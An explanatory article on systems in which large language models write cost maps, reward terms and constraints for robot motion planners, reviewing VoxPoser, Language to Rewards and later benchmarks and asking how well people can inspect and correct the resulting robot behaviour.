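# Language models that write cost and value maps for robot motion planners, and whether people can oversee robots through them

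## How a motion planner works and what the language model adds

Motion planning means moving a robot from where it is to where it should be, without collisions and within the limits of its joints and motors. Engineers give a conventional motion planner a model of the robot, a model of its surroundings and a numerical objective that scores possible movements, and the program searches for a movement with a good score. Since 2023 several research groups have had a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can also write computer code, write that objective. In *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the model wrote code that builds a three-dimensional map of good and bad places for a robot arm. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), it set the terms and weights of a score for a four-legged robot and a robot hand.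 In both systems a conventional program still computed the movement.

The language model writes an objective for the planner, which can be a map, a set of weighted terms or a list of conditions. This objective exists as code and numbers before the robot moves, so a person could in principle read it and change it. It is harder to say whether people can oversee a robot this way, and much depends on what the planner does with the objective.

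### Trajectories, costs and constraints

Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer with a vase beside it. Its hand can reach the handle in infinitely many ways, and each is a trajectory. Lynch and Park's textbook *Modern Robotics* defines a trajectory as the robot's position as a function of time, so it specifies how fast the hand passes the vase as well as the path it takes.

A cost function assigns each trajectory a number, with lower numbers for better trajectories. Many papers use reward instead, which is the same quantity with the opposite sign. The University of Illinois textbook *Robotic Systems* defines the total cost as a weighted sum, J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …, where each term measures something such as effort or distance from the goal, and its weight sets how much it counts. The designer uses the cost function to specify what the robot should do, and the algorithm works out how to do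 it.

Whether the hand avoids the vase depends on both the weight and the length of the detour. Suppose the direct route to the handle is 40 centimetres long and skims the vase, while a detour that keeps well clear is 55 centimetres long. Each centimetre costs one point, and skimming the vase costs ten points times a weight. With the weight at 1, the direct route costs 50 and the detour 55, so the hand skims the vase. With the weight at 2, the direct route costs 60, so the hand takes the detour. If somebody then puts a box on the table and the detour grows to 70 centimetres, the hand skims the vase again, even though the objective hasn't changed.

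A constraint prevents this kind of trade because the motion must satisfy it, whatever breaking it would gain. For example, a constraint never to come within ten centimetres of the vase rules out the direct route, however the costs are weighted. The planner may then find no permissible motion, whereas a weighted cost would still have produced a least bad one. The review *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2023) formally describes constraints as dividing the robot's possible states into a free region and everything else, with a valid path staying inside the free region from start to goal.

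Costs and constraints usually appear together. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, give the standard form for self-driving cars, and it carries over to arms with little change:

minimise the sum of J(xᵢ, uᵢ) over all steps, plus a final cost J(x_N), subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with x and u inside their limits and every xᵢ in free space.

Here xᵢ is the state of the machine at step i, uᵢ is the command at that step, and f is a model that predicts the next state from xᵢ and uᵢ. The condition on f keeps the plan physically possible, and the last condition keeps the machine from hitting obstacles such as furniture.

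Designers can also move a constraint into the objective, as a penalty that grows as the robot nears the obstacle. The University of Illinois textbook distinguishes hard penalties, which rise to infinity at the point of contact, from soft ones, which stay finite and prevent a collision only if their weight is high enough. In its example, a point moves towards a goal with a round obstacle in the way, and without the penalty the optimal path runs through the obstacle. A planner uses only the objective and constraints it is given, so if they leave out the vase, it does nothing to avoid it.

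### Costs laid out as a map

Much of what a robot should seek or avoid depends on location, so a costmap stores this information by location. Nav2's *Environmental Representation*, part of the manual for an open-source navigation system for mobile robots, describes a regular two-dimensional grid in which each cell holds a cost. Planners search the whole grid for a route or sample it near the robot to choose the next movement. Cells that contain an obstacle get a prohibitive value, which ROS Wiki's *costmap_2d* labels "lethal". The cost of the surrounding cells falls with distance from the obstacle, so the robot prefers to keep some distance even where it could squeeze past. In Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters*, this decay is exponential and extends 0.55 metres by default.

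People used such maps to intervene in robots' behaviour before language models were involved. Nav2 lets people mark keep-out zones, speed limits and preferred lanes on an annotated copy of the map, and the robot's behaviour changes in the marked areas. VoxPoser's value maps extend this idea to three dimensions. Each cell of a grid over the robot's surroundings holds a number for how desirable it is to be there. In the drawer example, the numbers are high at the handle and low around the vase.

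### From a score to a movement

The optimizer is the program that searches for the motion with the lowest cost. The thesis *Towards reliable real-time trajectory optimization* (2024) sorts planners into three broad classes. Graph search looks for the route with the lowest cost through a network of points. Sampling-based planning scatters random configurations and connects the ones it can reach safely. Trajectory optimization starts from a whole motion and improves it. According to the thesis, trajectory optimization has become the default in recent years because designers can encode a robot's behaviour in the costs and constraints. This also makes it well suited to use with a language model.

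A very simple optimizer of this kind comes from Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, who built it as a teaching baseline and found it surprisingly competitive. It runs in a loop:

1. Take the current plan, a short sequence of commands, and make a number of randomly altered copies.
2. Simulate the plan and all its copies from the robot's present state, using a physics model.
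3. Add up the cost along each simulated motion and keep the cheapest as the new plan.
4. Carry out the beginning of that plan, measure where the robot now is, and start again.

Other optimizers use calculus instead of random copies. They calculate which direction of small change would lower the plan's cost, then change the plan in that direction. The rest of the loop stays the same. Planning a short way ahead, acting on the first part and planning again is called model predictive control (MPC). Todorov describes the result in his lecture slides, *Trajectory optimization*: "There is always a plan, the plan changes all the time". In the simulated examples of Howell and colleagues, one round of planning took between 1 and 20 milliseconds. If somebody nudges the vase and the arm's sensors detect the change, an arm under MPC can adjust within a few rounds.

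The loop has two weaknesses that bear on oversight. It ignores costs beyond the planning horizon, and it can settle on a poor plan. Most cost functions in robotics have many local minima, which are plans that no small change can improve. An optimizer that improves a plan step by step may stop at one of these even when a much better plan exists. The University of Illinois textbook shows this with a pendulum that should stay upright. The optimizer finds a single strong push that holds the pendulum up when it starts from one guess, but it swings the pendulum down through the bottom and up the other side when it starts from a guess in which the pendulum falls. The objective was the same both times, so someone who had read only the objective could not have predicted which motion the optimizer would produce.

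### Why the language model writes the objective

Choosing the cost terms and their weights takes skill. To make a simulated humanoid stand, Howell and colleagues used six terms. The height of the head above the feet had a weight of 100, and the speed of the joints had a weight of 0.01. No single term specifies standing up; the behaviour results from minimising the weighted sum. A newcomer would struggle to explain why the weight on joint speed is 0.01 rather than 1.

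Researchers tried to derive such numbers from language before large language models existed. *Efficient Generation of Motion Plans from Attribute-Based Natural Language Instructions* (2017) mapped instructions to the weights and parameters of an optimizer's cost functions, including those for collision avoidance, smoothness and the speed of the robot's hand. In 2022, as Huang and colleagues note, Sharma and colleagues trained a network to turn instructions into two-dimensional costmaps. Systems that learn to map language to costs generally need examples that pair the two, and they tend to fail on cases unlike those examples. A large language model already has broad knowledge of everyday objects such as drawers and vases, and it can write code.

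Huang and colleagues call it impractical for the language model to write the motor commands as well, because control signals run at high frequency and in many dimensions at once. Yu and colleagues add that low-level commands depend on the hardware and are rare in the text that language models learn from. People also seldom give instructions as motor commands. They ask for a "robot standing up", to use Yu and colleagues' example, rather than for 15 newton-metres at the hip motor. Instructions and cost functions both describe outcomes, so translating one into the other is comparatively direct. The language model also needs to rewrite the objective only when the task changes, whereas motor commands change many times a second. Howell and colleagues had already suggested that a high-level agent might set the cost function while the optimizer computed the torques, and three of them co-wrote *Language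 to Rewards* the following year.

These arguments are about data and speed, and they were made about the language models of 2023, not neural networks in general. Many neural networks do output motor commands after training on large amounts of robot data. But some division of labour is still needed. In their survey *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) stress that high-level reasoning in physical systems has to fit with low-level controllers, and that the tasks demand precision and physical feasibility.

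### The chain from instruction to motion

In Huang and colleagues' version of the drawer example, a person tells the robot to "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase". The language model writes a program that sets the objective: the hand should go to the handle, the handle should then move outwards, and the area around the vase should be avoided. Grounding ties the word "vase" in that program to a position in the robot's sensor data. Usually a separate vision model finds the vase in the camera image, and a depth reading places it in space. The optimizer then searches for a trajectory that scores well on the grounded objective, and a low-level controller moves the joints along it. While the arm moves, the positions update and the optimizer replans, but the objective can stay as the language model wrote it until the next phase of the task.

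Two related designs look similar from the outside. In the first, a single model takes in the instruction and the camera image and outputs actions directly, without writing an objective that people could read. In the second, a language model writes a reward function, and engineers use it to train a policy, a network that picks the actions. After training, the robot runs the policy without using the reward function, so editing the reward file changes nothing until somebody retrains the policy. In a system that plans with an optimizer, a changed weight can take effect at the next round of planning.

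A common complaint about the first design is that it has no objective people can read. Hu and colleagues report that end-to-end driving systems are criticized for their opacity, which makes them hard to debug and verify. They write that developers often limit learned components to higher-level decisions and keep more predictable conventional methods underneath as a safeguard. Putting a language model on top of an optimizer follows the same division, but a predictable optimizer doesn't protect against a bad objective, because it optimizes a bad objective as thoroughly as a good one.

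### What an overseer can look at

An overseer is anyone, such as a home user, operator, engineer or auditor, who has to judge or change what the robot is about to do. They can inspect four things in the chain.

The easiest version to read is a paraphrase in words. The system of Yu and colleagues always produces one, because a first language model describes the intended motion in plain sentences and a second turns that description into code. But a sentence such as "the hand stays away from the vase" doesn't specify how far away, and the optimizer never receives it. The optimizer's input comes from the code and its weights, which are exact but take some training to interpret. An overseer who reads in the code that the vase has a weight of 2 still has to work out how long a detour the robot will take to avoid it.

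The code also refers to the vase by name, and only the grounded map shows where the system has placed it. Huang and colleagues print their value maps as coloured volumes over the scene, and a layperson might well notice a patch of colour over the wrong object. The planned path comes last and is the closest of the four to what the robot will do. The interface of Howell and colleagues draws the current plan and the sampled alternatives as traces in the simulated scene, beside sliders for the cost weights, so a researcher can move a slider and watch the behaviour change. The path is also the shortest-lived of the four, since the next round of planning may replace it, and it does not show why the robot takes that route.

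How much this helps an overseer depends on four questions. The first is whether the motion follows from the objective. It may not if the optimizer stops in a local minimum, or if the system contains a bypass, a route by which the language model or another learned component affects the motion without going through the written objective. The second is whether the objective is right. It may fail to express what the person wanted (a specification error), or it may be worded correctly but attached to the wrong vase or to none (a grounding error). The third is whether people can read the objective well enough to predict what the robot will do. The fourth is whether people who notice a problem can correct it before the hand reaches the vase, without disrupting other behaviour that depended on the same numbers.

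## Value maps written as code: VoxPoser

VoxPoser is closer to the costmaps of mobile robots than the other systems in which a language model writes the objective. Huang and colleagues built it on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, without training the model further or giving it examples of robot movements. GPT-4 receives several prompts, each for one job and with 5 to 20 worked examples. The code it writes for one job can call GPT-4 again for the next.

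### From an instruction to a grid of numbers

Given the drawer instruction, GPT-4 first divides the task into phases, such as grasping the handle and pulling the drawer open, and each phase gets its own maps. The code also specifies an "entity of interest", the thing whose movement the maps guide. While the robot reaches for the handle, this is the robot's hand. In other tasks it is an object or part of one, such as a block the robot has to push.

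GPT-4 doesn't see the scene, so its code has to fetch positions from vision models. In simplified form, and with numbers invented for illustration, the code for the vase might read:

```
vase = detect("vase")[0]
avoidance_map = get_empty_avoidance_map()
set_voxel_by_radius(avoidance_map, vase["position"], radius_cm=10, value=1)
```

The first line finds the vase, the second creates a grid of zeros, and the third sets every cell within ten centimetres of the vase to 1. GPT-4 has turned "watch out" into a radius and a value, and anyone who can read Python can check both.

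The detect function runs several steps that the code above doesn't show. OWL-ViT, a detector that accepts object names in free text, draws a box around the vase in the camera image. Another vision model, Segment Anything, traces the outline of the object inside the box, and a third, XMEM, tracks that outline from frame to frame. The function then uses depth readings to convert the outlined pixels into points in space. If OWL-ViT boxes a jug by mistake, the three lines of code don't change, but the robot avoids the jug instead of the vase.

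Each map is a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, or a million in all. If the grid covered a cube one metre wide, each cell would be one centimetre across. VoxPoser has five kinds of map:

| Map | What each cell holds | Default | How the planner uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordance | how strongly the cell attracts the entity | 0 | optimizes it, weight 2 |
| Avoidance | how strongly the cell repels the entity | 0 | optimizes it, weight 1 |
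| Rotation | the orientation of the hand | current orientation | imposes it afterwards |
| Velocity | speed as a multiple of the default | 1 | imposes it afterwards |
| Gripper | open (0) or closed (1) | current state | imposes it afterwards |

The code leaves most cells of an affordance map at zero, so the map gives no direction to a hand on the far side of the table. VoxPoser therefore applies a Euclidean distance transform, which uses each cell's distance from the nearest marked cell to make the values improve steadily towards the handle. It blurs avoidance maps with a Gaussian filter instead. The repulsion then fades out around the vase, and the ten centimetres in the code no longer mark an exact boundary in the map that the planner receives.

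### How the planner uses the maps

To score a path, Huang and colleagues add up the values of the cells that the entity passes through and reverse the sign, so that high values give a low cost:

task cost = −[V(p₁) + V(p₂) + … + V(pₙ)]

Here pⱼ is the entity's cell at step j, and V(pⱼ) is the value of that cell. The general formulation also adds a cost for effort or time and requires the motion to stay within the robot's physical limits. VoxPoser's planner for moving the hand optimizes only the affordance and avoidance maps. It normalizes them to a common scale, then combines them with weights of 2 and 1, respectively.

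A cell's value is twice its affordance minus its avoidance. According to the paper's appendix, high affordance attracts the hand and high avoidance repels it, so avoidance must enter as a penalty. The paper defines the cost as the negative of the weighted sum of both maps, but taken literally, that would give cells with high avoidance a low cost and draw the hand toward the vase.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hand can move to either of two cells, and that each cell's score is twice its affordance minus its avoidance. Cell X, beside the vase, has an affordance of 0.9 and an avoidance of 0.6, so it scores 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. Cell Y, further from the vase, has an affordance of 0.7 and an avoidance of 0.1, so it scores 1.3, and the hand goes to Y. If Y's affordance fell to 0.6, perhaps because the way round had become longer, Y would score 1.1 and the hand would go past the vase, even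 though the avoidance map had not changed.

The avoidance map thus expresses a preference, which the planner will override if affordance is high enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the highest avoidance value offsets only half the range of affordance. The field's terminology obscures this, since Huang and colleagues also use the term "constraint maps", and the survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) classifies VoxPoser as constraint-based planning. A strict constraint, which some later systems have the model write, would rule out cell X however high its affordance.

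The weights of 2 and 1 are part of the planner, not the code GPT-4 writes, so an overseer who reads only that code won't see how heavily the planner weighs the vase against the handle. The planner also normalizes the map, so if the vase is the only obstacle, changing its value from 1 to 5 has no effect. The value matters only relative to those of other obstacles on the same map.

The planner finds the path by greedy search, which takes the best available next cell at each step. This is fast, but it doesn't compare whole routes, so the hand can get stuck in the kind of local minimum shown in the pendulum example. The robot carries out the first step of the path and then plans again, five times a second. Huang and colleagues explain on their project page that the code stays the same throughout a phase, so the system stores it and reruns it on new camera data. If somebody moves the vase, the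 same three lines produce a new map with the repulsion in a new place. An overseer who approves the code before the arm starts is therefore approving a rule for drawing maps that change with the scene.

The planner chooses positions without using the rotation, velocity and gripper maps. It then looks up the orientation, speed and gripper state for each position in those maps and applies them. If GPT-4 writes a velocity of 3 around the vase, the hand speeds up there, because no cost term weighs speed against anything else. Through these maps, the language model influences the motion more directly than the word "objective" suggests.

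The planner considers only the path of the hand, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation. The forearm or elbow could sweep through the cells around the vase without adding to the task cost. When the entity of interest is an object, the cost depends on the cells that the object crosses, and a separate procedure works out how to move it. That procedure samples random pushes, each with a contact point, direction and distance, and predicts the result of each by shifting the object's points that distance in that direction. A ready-made pushing routine then carries out the best push.

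### The experiments of 2023

Huang and colleagues tested VoxPoser on a real Franka Emika Panda arm at a table, with two depth cameras. The five tasks were moving to one object while staying away from another, setting out cutlery for pasta, closing a drawer, opening a vitamin bottle and sweeping paper into a dustpan. The robot attempted each task ten times undisturbed and ten times while the experimenters pushed it, moved objects or undid its progress, for example by pulling the drawer back open as the robot closed it. VoxPoser succeeded in 88% of the undisturbed trials and 70% of the disturbed ones.

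*VoxPoser* compares its method with a baseline in which a language model controls the same arm through a short list of primitives, which are ready-made commands such as "move to this position" or "close the gripper". The baseline, which followed earlier work by Liang and colleagues called *Code as Policies*, succeeded in 24% of undisturbed trials and in none of the 50 disturbed ones. VoxPoser's advantage in the disturbed trials probably comes as much from its constant replanning as from its maps, because a fixed chain of commands cannot respond when somebody moves the target. The list of primitives was also deliberately sparse and had no command for picking up and placing an object.

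The task most similar to the vase example was moving to one object while staying away from another. VoxPoser succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and in 8 of 10 under disturbance, while the baseline failed every time. But with only ten trials, nine successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

A larger test in simulation used 13 tasks with coloured blocks, lines and a cabinet of drawers, and 2,766 different instructions. It asked how well each method copes with wordings and details, such as colours or distances, that appeared neither in GPT-4's prompts nor in the training data of the rival method. That rival was a variant of the costmap network that Sharma and colleagues had trained. The figures are success rates over 20 episodes per task:

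| Tasks | Instructions | Details | Learned costmap | Language model with primitives | VoxPoser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | seen | seen | 21.0% | 41.0% | 64.0% |
| Handling objects | seen | unseen | 3.0% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Handling objects | unseen | unseen | 0.0% | 17.5% | 65.0% |
| Spatial conditions | seen | seen | 53.8% | 43.8% | 77.5% |
| Spatial conditions | seen | unseen | 3.8% | 25.0% | 58.8% |
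| Spatial conditions | unseen | unseen | 0.0% | 25.0% | 76.7% |

The learned costmap worked tolerably under the spatial conditions it had trained on, but its performance dropped sharply when the details changed. VoxPoser kept most of its performance. This is good evidence for using a language model to write the map, since both methods passed a map to a motion planner and differed mainly in how they produced it.

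One of the 13 tasks bears directly on safety. The robot had to reach a position while staying at least a given number of centimetres from an object, a hard limit that VoxPoser had to express as a map. It succeeded in 85% of episodes with familiar details and 90% with new ones, compared with 15% and 20% for the primitives. For a person who has asked for a minimum distance, failure in 10% to 15% of episodes is still a lot, whether the robot came too close or missed its target. Success fell to 45% and 55% when the robot had to push a block to a position while keeping it away from an obstacle.

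VoxPoser did poorly at first on tasks with more complicated contact. In simulation, its unaided trajectories opened a door in 6.7% of attempts and a fridge in 18.3%. The trajectories were mostly sensible (the hand pressed the door handle down before pulling), but a map of good and bad places doesn't describe how a latch or hinge will react. Huang and colleagues then let the robot learn a model of those reactions by trying small variations on VoxPoser's trajectories. With less than three minutes of practice, success rose to 88.3% for the door and 91.7% for the fridge. Robots that practised without starting from the trajectories hit the 12-hour limit and still did worse. The language model's contribution was therefore valuable, but the final movement also depended on a learned model that the map doesn't show.

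### Where the errors came from

Huang and colleagues sorted the failures in simulation by source, which they could do because the simulator gives the true positions and physics. Failures were specification errors if the map or its parameters were wrong, perception errors if the vision models got the scene wrong, and dynamics errors if the planner wrongly predicted the effect of a movement. VoxPoser had the fewest specification errors of the three methods. The comparison slightly favors VoxPoser because the learned costmap takes in the camera image directly, with no separate perception stage, so all its visual mistakes counted as specification errors.

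On the real robot, most errors came from perception. The detector was sensitive to how objects initially lay on the table and less reliable with parts of objects, such as handles, than with whole ones. As with the jug, these errors are not visible in the generated code.

Specification errors can at least show up in what the language model writes. In one demonstration, the robot had to use a ramp to find out which of two blocks was heavier. VoxPoser's plan was to push both blocks off the ramp and take the one that travelled farther as the heavier. Huang and colleagues point out that without friction both would travel equally far. A reader who knew some school physics could have caught the error before the robot moved.

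### Later comparisons

VoxPoser became a standard baseline for newer methods, and it scores much lower in their comparisons than it did in 2023. The least favorable comparison is in *ReKep* (2024), which shares VoxPoser's lead author. ReKep replaces the value map with constraints on how marked points on objects relate, for example that the spout of a teapot must line up with a cup. A newer model, GPT-4o, writes these constraints. Over seven real tasks with ten trials each, VoxPoser succeeded in 10.0% of trials and ReKep in 44.3%. On three of the tasks with disturbances, the success rates were 6.7% and 26.7%.

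The new tasks, which included pouring tea and folding garments with two arms, were much harder, and VoxPoser failed all 30 trials on the two-armed robot. Its maps guide one entity through space, so they suit instructions like "go there, but keep away from that" but work poorly when two sleeves have to fold over together. *ReKep* also tried constraints that people had written by hand, and success rose to 68.6%, so many of the automatic version's remaining failures came from the written objective rather than the search for a motion.

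*A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation with VLM-Generated Iterative Keypoint Rewards* (2025) shows a different kind of weakness in VoxPoser. The robot had to push a shoe box aside to make space, then place two shoes on a rack one after the other. VoxPoser completed the first step in 5 of 10 runs, the second in 1 and the third in none, while the paper's new system, IKER, completed them in 8, 5 and 4. A failed step ended the run, so the later scores include the earlier failures. The experimenters gave VoxPoser the complete plan, and also gave it the true positions of the objects because its detector confused left and right shoes. With this help in perception and planning, the robot still pushed the box too far or not far enough, missed grasps because it closed the gripper around the centre of an object, bumped into things while carrying a shoe, and stacked one shoe on the other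 so that both fell.

The same comparison calls VoxPoser's plans "open-loop", which is true of the objective but not of the path. VoxPoser replans the path at 5 Hz as objects move, but the code stays fixed, so if the box ends up in the wrong place, nothing revises the objective for the next step. IKER does revise its objective between steps, but it uses the reward to train a policy, so an edit takes effect only after retraining.

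*CodeDiffuser* (2025) likewise shows VoxPoser failing to grasp target objects in simulation, and attributes VoxPoser's limits to simplified physics and dependence on a pre-trained grasp planner. In the paper's task, a robot has to push neighbouring books aside to make space, a skill that CodeDiffuser's own policy learns from demonstrations. A map that marked those books as obstacles would hinder the task.

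*Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) scores candidate trajectories on a three-dimensional grid that it credits to VoxPoser. It fills the grid with positions taken directly from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, instead of having a model write code to compute the values. It also reverses the sign, putting −1 at the goal. An overseer can still inspect the map if they know which sign means good, but they can't read a program to see how the values were produced.

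By 2026, researchers usually compared their methods with systems newer than VoxPoser. *ZeroDex* (2026), for instance, tests its method for robot hands against ReKep and another newer system, but not VoxPoser. Robots without task-specific training also became far more capable. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports that its system AMP1, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, completed 82.8% of the tasks in RoboLab-120, a set of 120 manipulation tasks stated in ordinary language. Another system with the same model reached 25.3% on 30 of those tasks, so performance depends heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot.

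One premise of VoxPoser (2023) that has held up is that perception should supply the coordinates and the language model should write the program that uses them. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) had vision-language models state gripper positions directly, which failed in most episodes, even with an Opus model and a high reasoning effort. The strongest models could, however, write code that queries three-dimensional perception tools and then runs ready-made movements.

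### VoxPoser with models of 2026

The most informative later test for an overseer is a navigation benchmark. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapted VoxPoser to a mobile robot in simulated kitchens and ran it with eight recent vision-language models. The study used compact, open-weight models because they could plausibly run on a robot, so the results don't describe the strongest models of 2026. In each of 625 scenarios, the robot had to pass an obstacle on its way to a goal. The obstacle varied between a living being such as a baby or a dog, a fragile object such as a vase, and a robust one such as a cardboard box, while the route and room stayed the same.

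VoxPoser was very good at avoiding collisions. Depending on the model, 94.9% to 99.5% of its successful runs were collision-free. The rate was 77.8% to 89.5% for a method in which the model picks waypoints marked on an image, and 40.6% to 57.8% for models that output actions directly.

Bae and colleagues also measured whether the robot was more careful around the obstacles that called for more care, since merely avoiding a collision is not enough when the obstacle is a baby. Their index combines clearance, speed and smoothness. It is 1 if the robot is always most careful around living beings and least careful around robust objects, 0 if its care doesn't depend on the kind of obstacle, and negative if the order is reversed. VoxPoser scored between 0.169 and 0.493, and it was the only method with a positive score for every model. Bae and colleagues suspect that this is because VoxPoser's code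 has to set a clearance and a speed for each obstacle, whereas a waypoint leaves the clearance implicit.

They then investigated what limited the score, using a single model, Qwen3.5-9B. When they asked it only for suitable clearances and speeds, its order of caution was almost perfect, at 0.98. When it had to write the whole navigation program, the values in its code scored only 0.45 and the resulting motion 0.38. The model could distinguish a baby from a box, but it used the distinction less consistently when it also had to write a program. Asking for the values separately and inserting them into the code raised the score for the written values to 0.97, but the score for the motion only to 0.39.

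The reason was that the clearance and the slow zone were measured from different points on the robot. The code gave each obstacle a clearance and, separately, a zone in which the robot should slow down. Suppose, for illustration, that the code requires 50 centimetres of clearance from a child and a slower speed within 60 centimetres. The clearance is measured from the edge of the robot's base, but the slower speed applies only once the centre of the base is inside the zone. If the base has a radius of 25 centimetres, its centre never comes closer than 75 centimetres to the child, so it never enters the slow zone and the robot passes at full speed. The written speed took effect in none of the tasks, either in the original VoxPoser setup or in the version with separately chosen values.

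A person who read that code would have found a sensible clearance and speed for the child, and would have expected the robot to slow down. Each number was right, but combining them was a mistake because the clearance could keep the robot out of the zone where it was meant to slow down. In the 2023 simulations, VoxPoser had succeeded in 95% to 100% of episodes when the robot had to change speed within a stated distance of a block, but those instructions specified the distance and included no such clearance.

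Bae and colleagues chose VoxPoser for the analysis because they could read the values in the code and compare them with the path, which is how they found the fault. To address it, they had the model choose the clearance first, then the speed and the size of the slow zone based on that clearance, and only then write the program. With this change, the slow zone was large enough to matter in 59.0% of tasks, and the index for the motion rose to 0.58. The share of all runs that reached the goal without a collision fell slightly, from 98.6% to 95.7%.

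## Reward terms, weights and constraints written by a model

Value maps suit instructions about where to go and what to avoid. But "stand up on your back feet" is about a body's height and tilt, and "open the drawer" is about how far a joint has moved. Other systems have the language model write such conditions directly, as terms of a score or as constraints. Some let the model fill in only the numbers that engineers leave blank, while others accept almost any expression.

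### Ready-made terms with open targets

In Language to Rewards, engineers wrote the reward terms and GPT-4 supplies the targets. GPT-4 first fills in a form. The form for the four-legged robot has blanks for the height, tilt, heading and speed of the torso, with optional lines for each foot. The form for the robot hand begins by naming the object the palm should move close to. GPT-4 then translates the completed form into code, using a short list of functions that set the targets. The optimizer, Howell and colleagues' MuJoCo MPC, uses a derivative-based method for the legged robot and Predictive Sampling for the hand.

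Yu and colleagues define the score as the usual weighted sum, with a minus sign that turns cost into reward:

R = −[w₁ · n(r₁) + w₂ · n(r₂) + …]

Each r is a residual, the difference between what the robot is doing and what the objective specifies. The norm n turns that difference into a number that is smallest when the difference is zero. A robot that meets every target scores zero, and missing any target lowers the score.

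For body height, the residual is h − ψ, where h is the height of the torso and ψ is the target height GPT-4 set. The prompt gives the torso height as about 0.3 metres when the robot stands on four feet and about 0.65 metres when it stands on two, so ψ should be 0.65 if the instruction is to stand upright like a human. The paper's appendix squares the residual and gives the term a weight of 1.0. With that target, the term is −1.0 × (0.3 − 0.65)² = −0.1225 when the robot is on four feet, −0.0025 when its torso is at 0.6 metres, and zero at 0.65 metres.

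A term's influence also depends on the other terms. Suppose GPT-4 also sets a target torso pitch of 90 degrees. Pitch has a weight of 0.6 and is measured in radians, so a level torso reduces the reward by 0.6 × 1.57² = 1.48, which is twelve times the loss from the missing height. A robot that tipped its torso upright without raising it would recover 92% of the lost reward. Someone who reads the height target of 0.65 metres in the code can't tell from that number how little height affects the reward.

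The weights aren't in the code because engineers, not GPT-4, set them in advance, aiming for terms of roughly equal magnitude. According to the paper's main text, the model sets both targets and weights, but the functions in the appendix accept only targets, or a value that switches a term off.

### An objective that matches the instruction and still fails

For "open the drawer", GPT-4 wrote two lines that matter:

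```
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")
set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)
```

The first line rewards a short distance between the palm and the handle, and the second rewards a fully open drawer. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write code straight from the instruction, without the form. That code often left out the line about the palm and the handle.

The weights in the appendix show why that matters. A closed drawer scores −10 wherever the hand is. Predictive Sampling compares many altered plans, but without the distance term they would all score −10 unless one happened to pull the handle, so the optimizer could not rank them. The distance term subtracts a further 0.8 when the palm is 40 centimetres from the handle and only 0.2 when it is 20 centimetres away, so plans that move the hand closer score higher.

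If the model wrote only the second line, an overseer who checked it against the instruction would approve it, because it states exactly what the person wants. But the drawer would stay shut, because the missing line helps the optimizer search. The form makes this omission less likely, since its first line is for specifying where the palm should go.

### The 17 tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks. Nine were for the four-legged robot and included turning towards the sunrise, rolling over and lifting a paw. The other eight were for a 20-joint hand on a seven-joint arm, with tasks such as lifting two objects at once and turning on a tap. GPT-4 wrote ten responses for each task, and the simulated robot ran each response 50 times.

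Running each response 50 times helps to show whether a failure comes from the reward or the optimizer. The reward is probably wrong if nearly all the runs fail, but if only some fail, the reward is usable and the optimizer is unreliable. With the right reward, the robot succeeded almost every time on most tasks, though it was less consistent at standing on two feet and setting a banana upright.

The full system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a Code as Policies baseline, in which GPT-4 combines ready-made commands. The full system's success rate was clearly higher on 11 of the 17 tasks and similar on the other six. The baseline did well when a command suited the task, such as touching an object, and poorly when the task required a new kind of movement. It had only three commands for the legged robot, so a richer set might have narrowed the gap, although one of the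 three already set joint angles directly.

The paper also reports a pass rate, which counts a task as solved if the best of several responses solves it. This is a fair test of whether GPT-4 can write a good reward at all, but in a home, somebody would have to know which response was best before the robot moved.

The list of functions also limits what the system can express. The functions for the hand cover the closeness of two objects, an object's height and orientation, and how far the drawer or tap is open. None of them rewards keeping away from something, and the prompt forbids GPT-4 from inventing others. In this version, GPT-4 can't turn "watch out for the vase" into a reward, however well it interprets the instruction. An engineer can learn this just by reading the list, before anyone gives the robot an instruction.

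Yu and colleagues discovered a similar gap when they moved from simulation to a real arm. The optimizer had found fast, intricate movements that scored well in simulation but that real hardware could not perform. No term discouraged these movements, so the researchers added one that penalizes high speeds of the hand and joints. With it, the real arm could push and grasp objects.

### Penalties can be outbid, constraints can leave no plan

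Engineers could add a term for avoidance to such a score. It would be a penalty, so a long enough detour could still outbid it, as in the first vase example. To state the difference from a constraint exactly, let L be the length of the hand's path in centimetres. Let v be the shortfall from a ten-centimetre margin: if the hand comes within four centimetres of the vase at its closest, v is 6, and if it never comes closer than ten, v is 0. The two versions of the problem are:

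penalty: minimise L + w × v

constraint: minimise L, subject to v = 0

If the direct path has a v of 6, the penalty makes the hand take a detour that keeps the full margin only if the detour adds less than 6w centimetres. The constraint rules out the direct path however long the detour is.

Suppose somebody pushes the vase to within eight centimetres of the drawer handle. Every path that ends at the handle now has a v of at least 2, so none satisfies the constraint. If the robot is also required to reach the handle, the problem is infeasible, so the planner has no plan to return. With the penalty instead of the constraint, the robot would still open the drawer, at an extra cost of at least 2w. Some people would want that, and others would want the robot to stop and ask. An infeasible problem does reveal the conflict, if the system reports it. The robot then does whatever engineers programmed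 for this case, which could be to stop or to drop the constraint.

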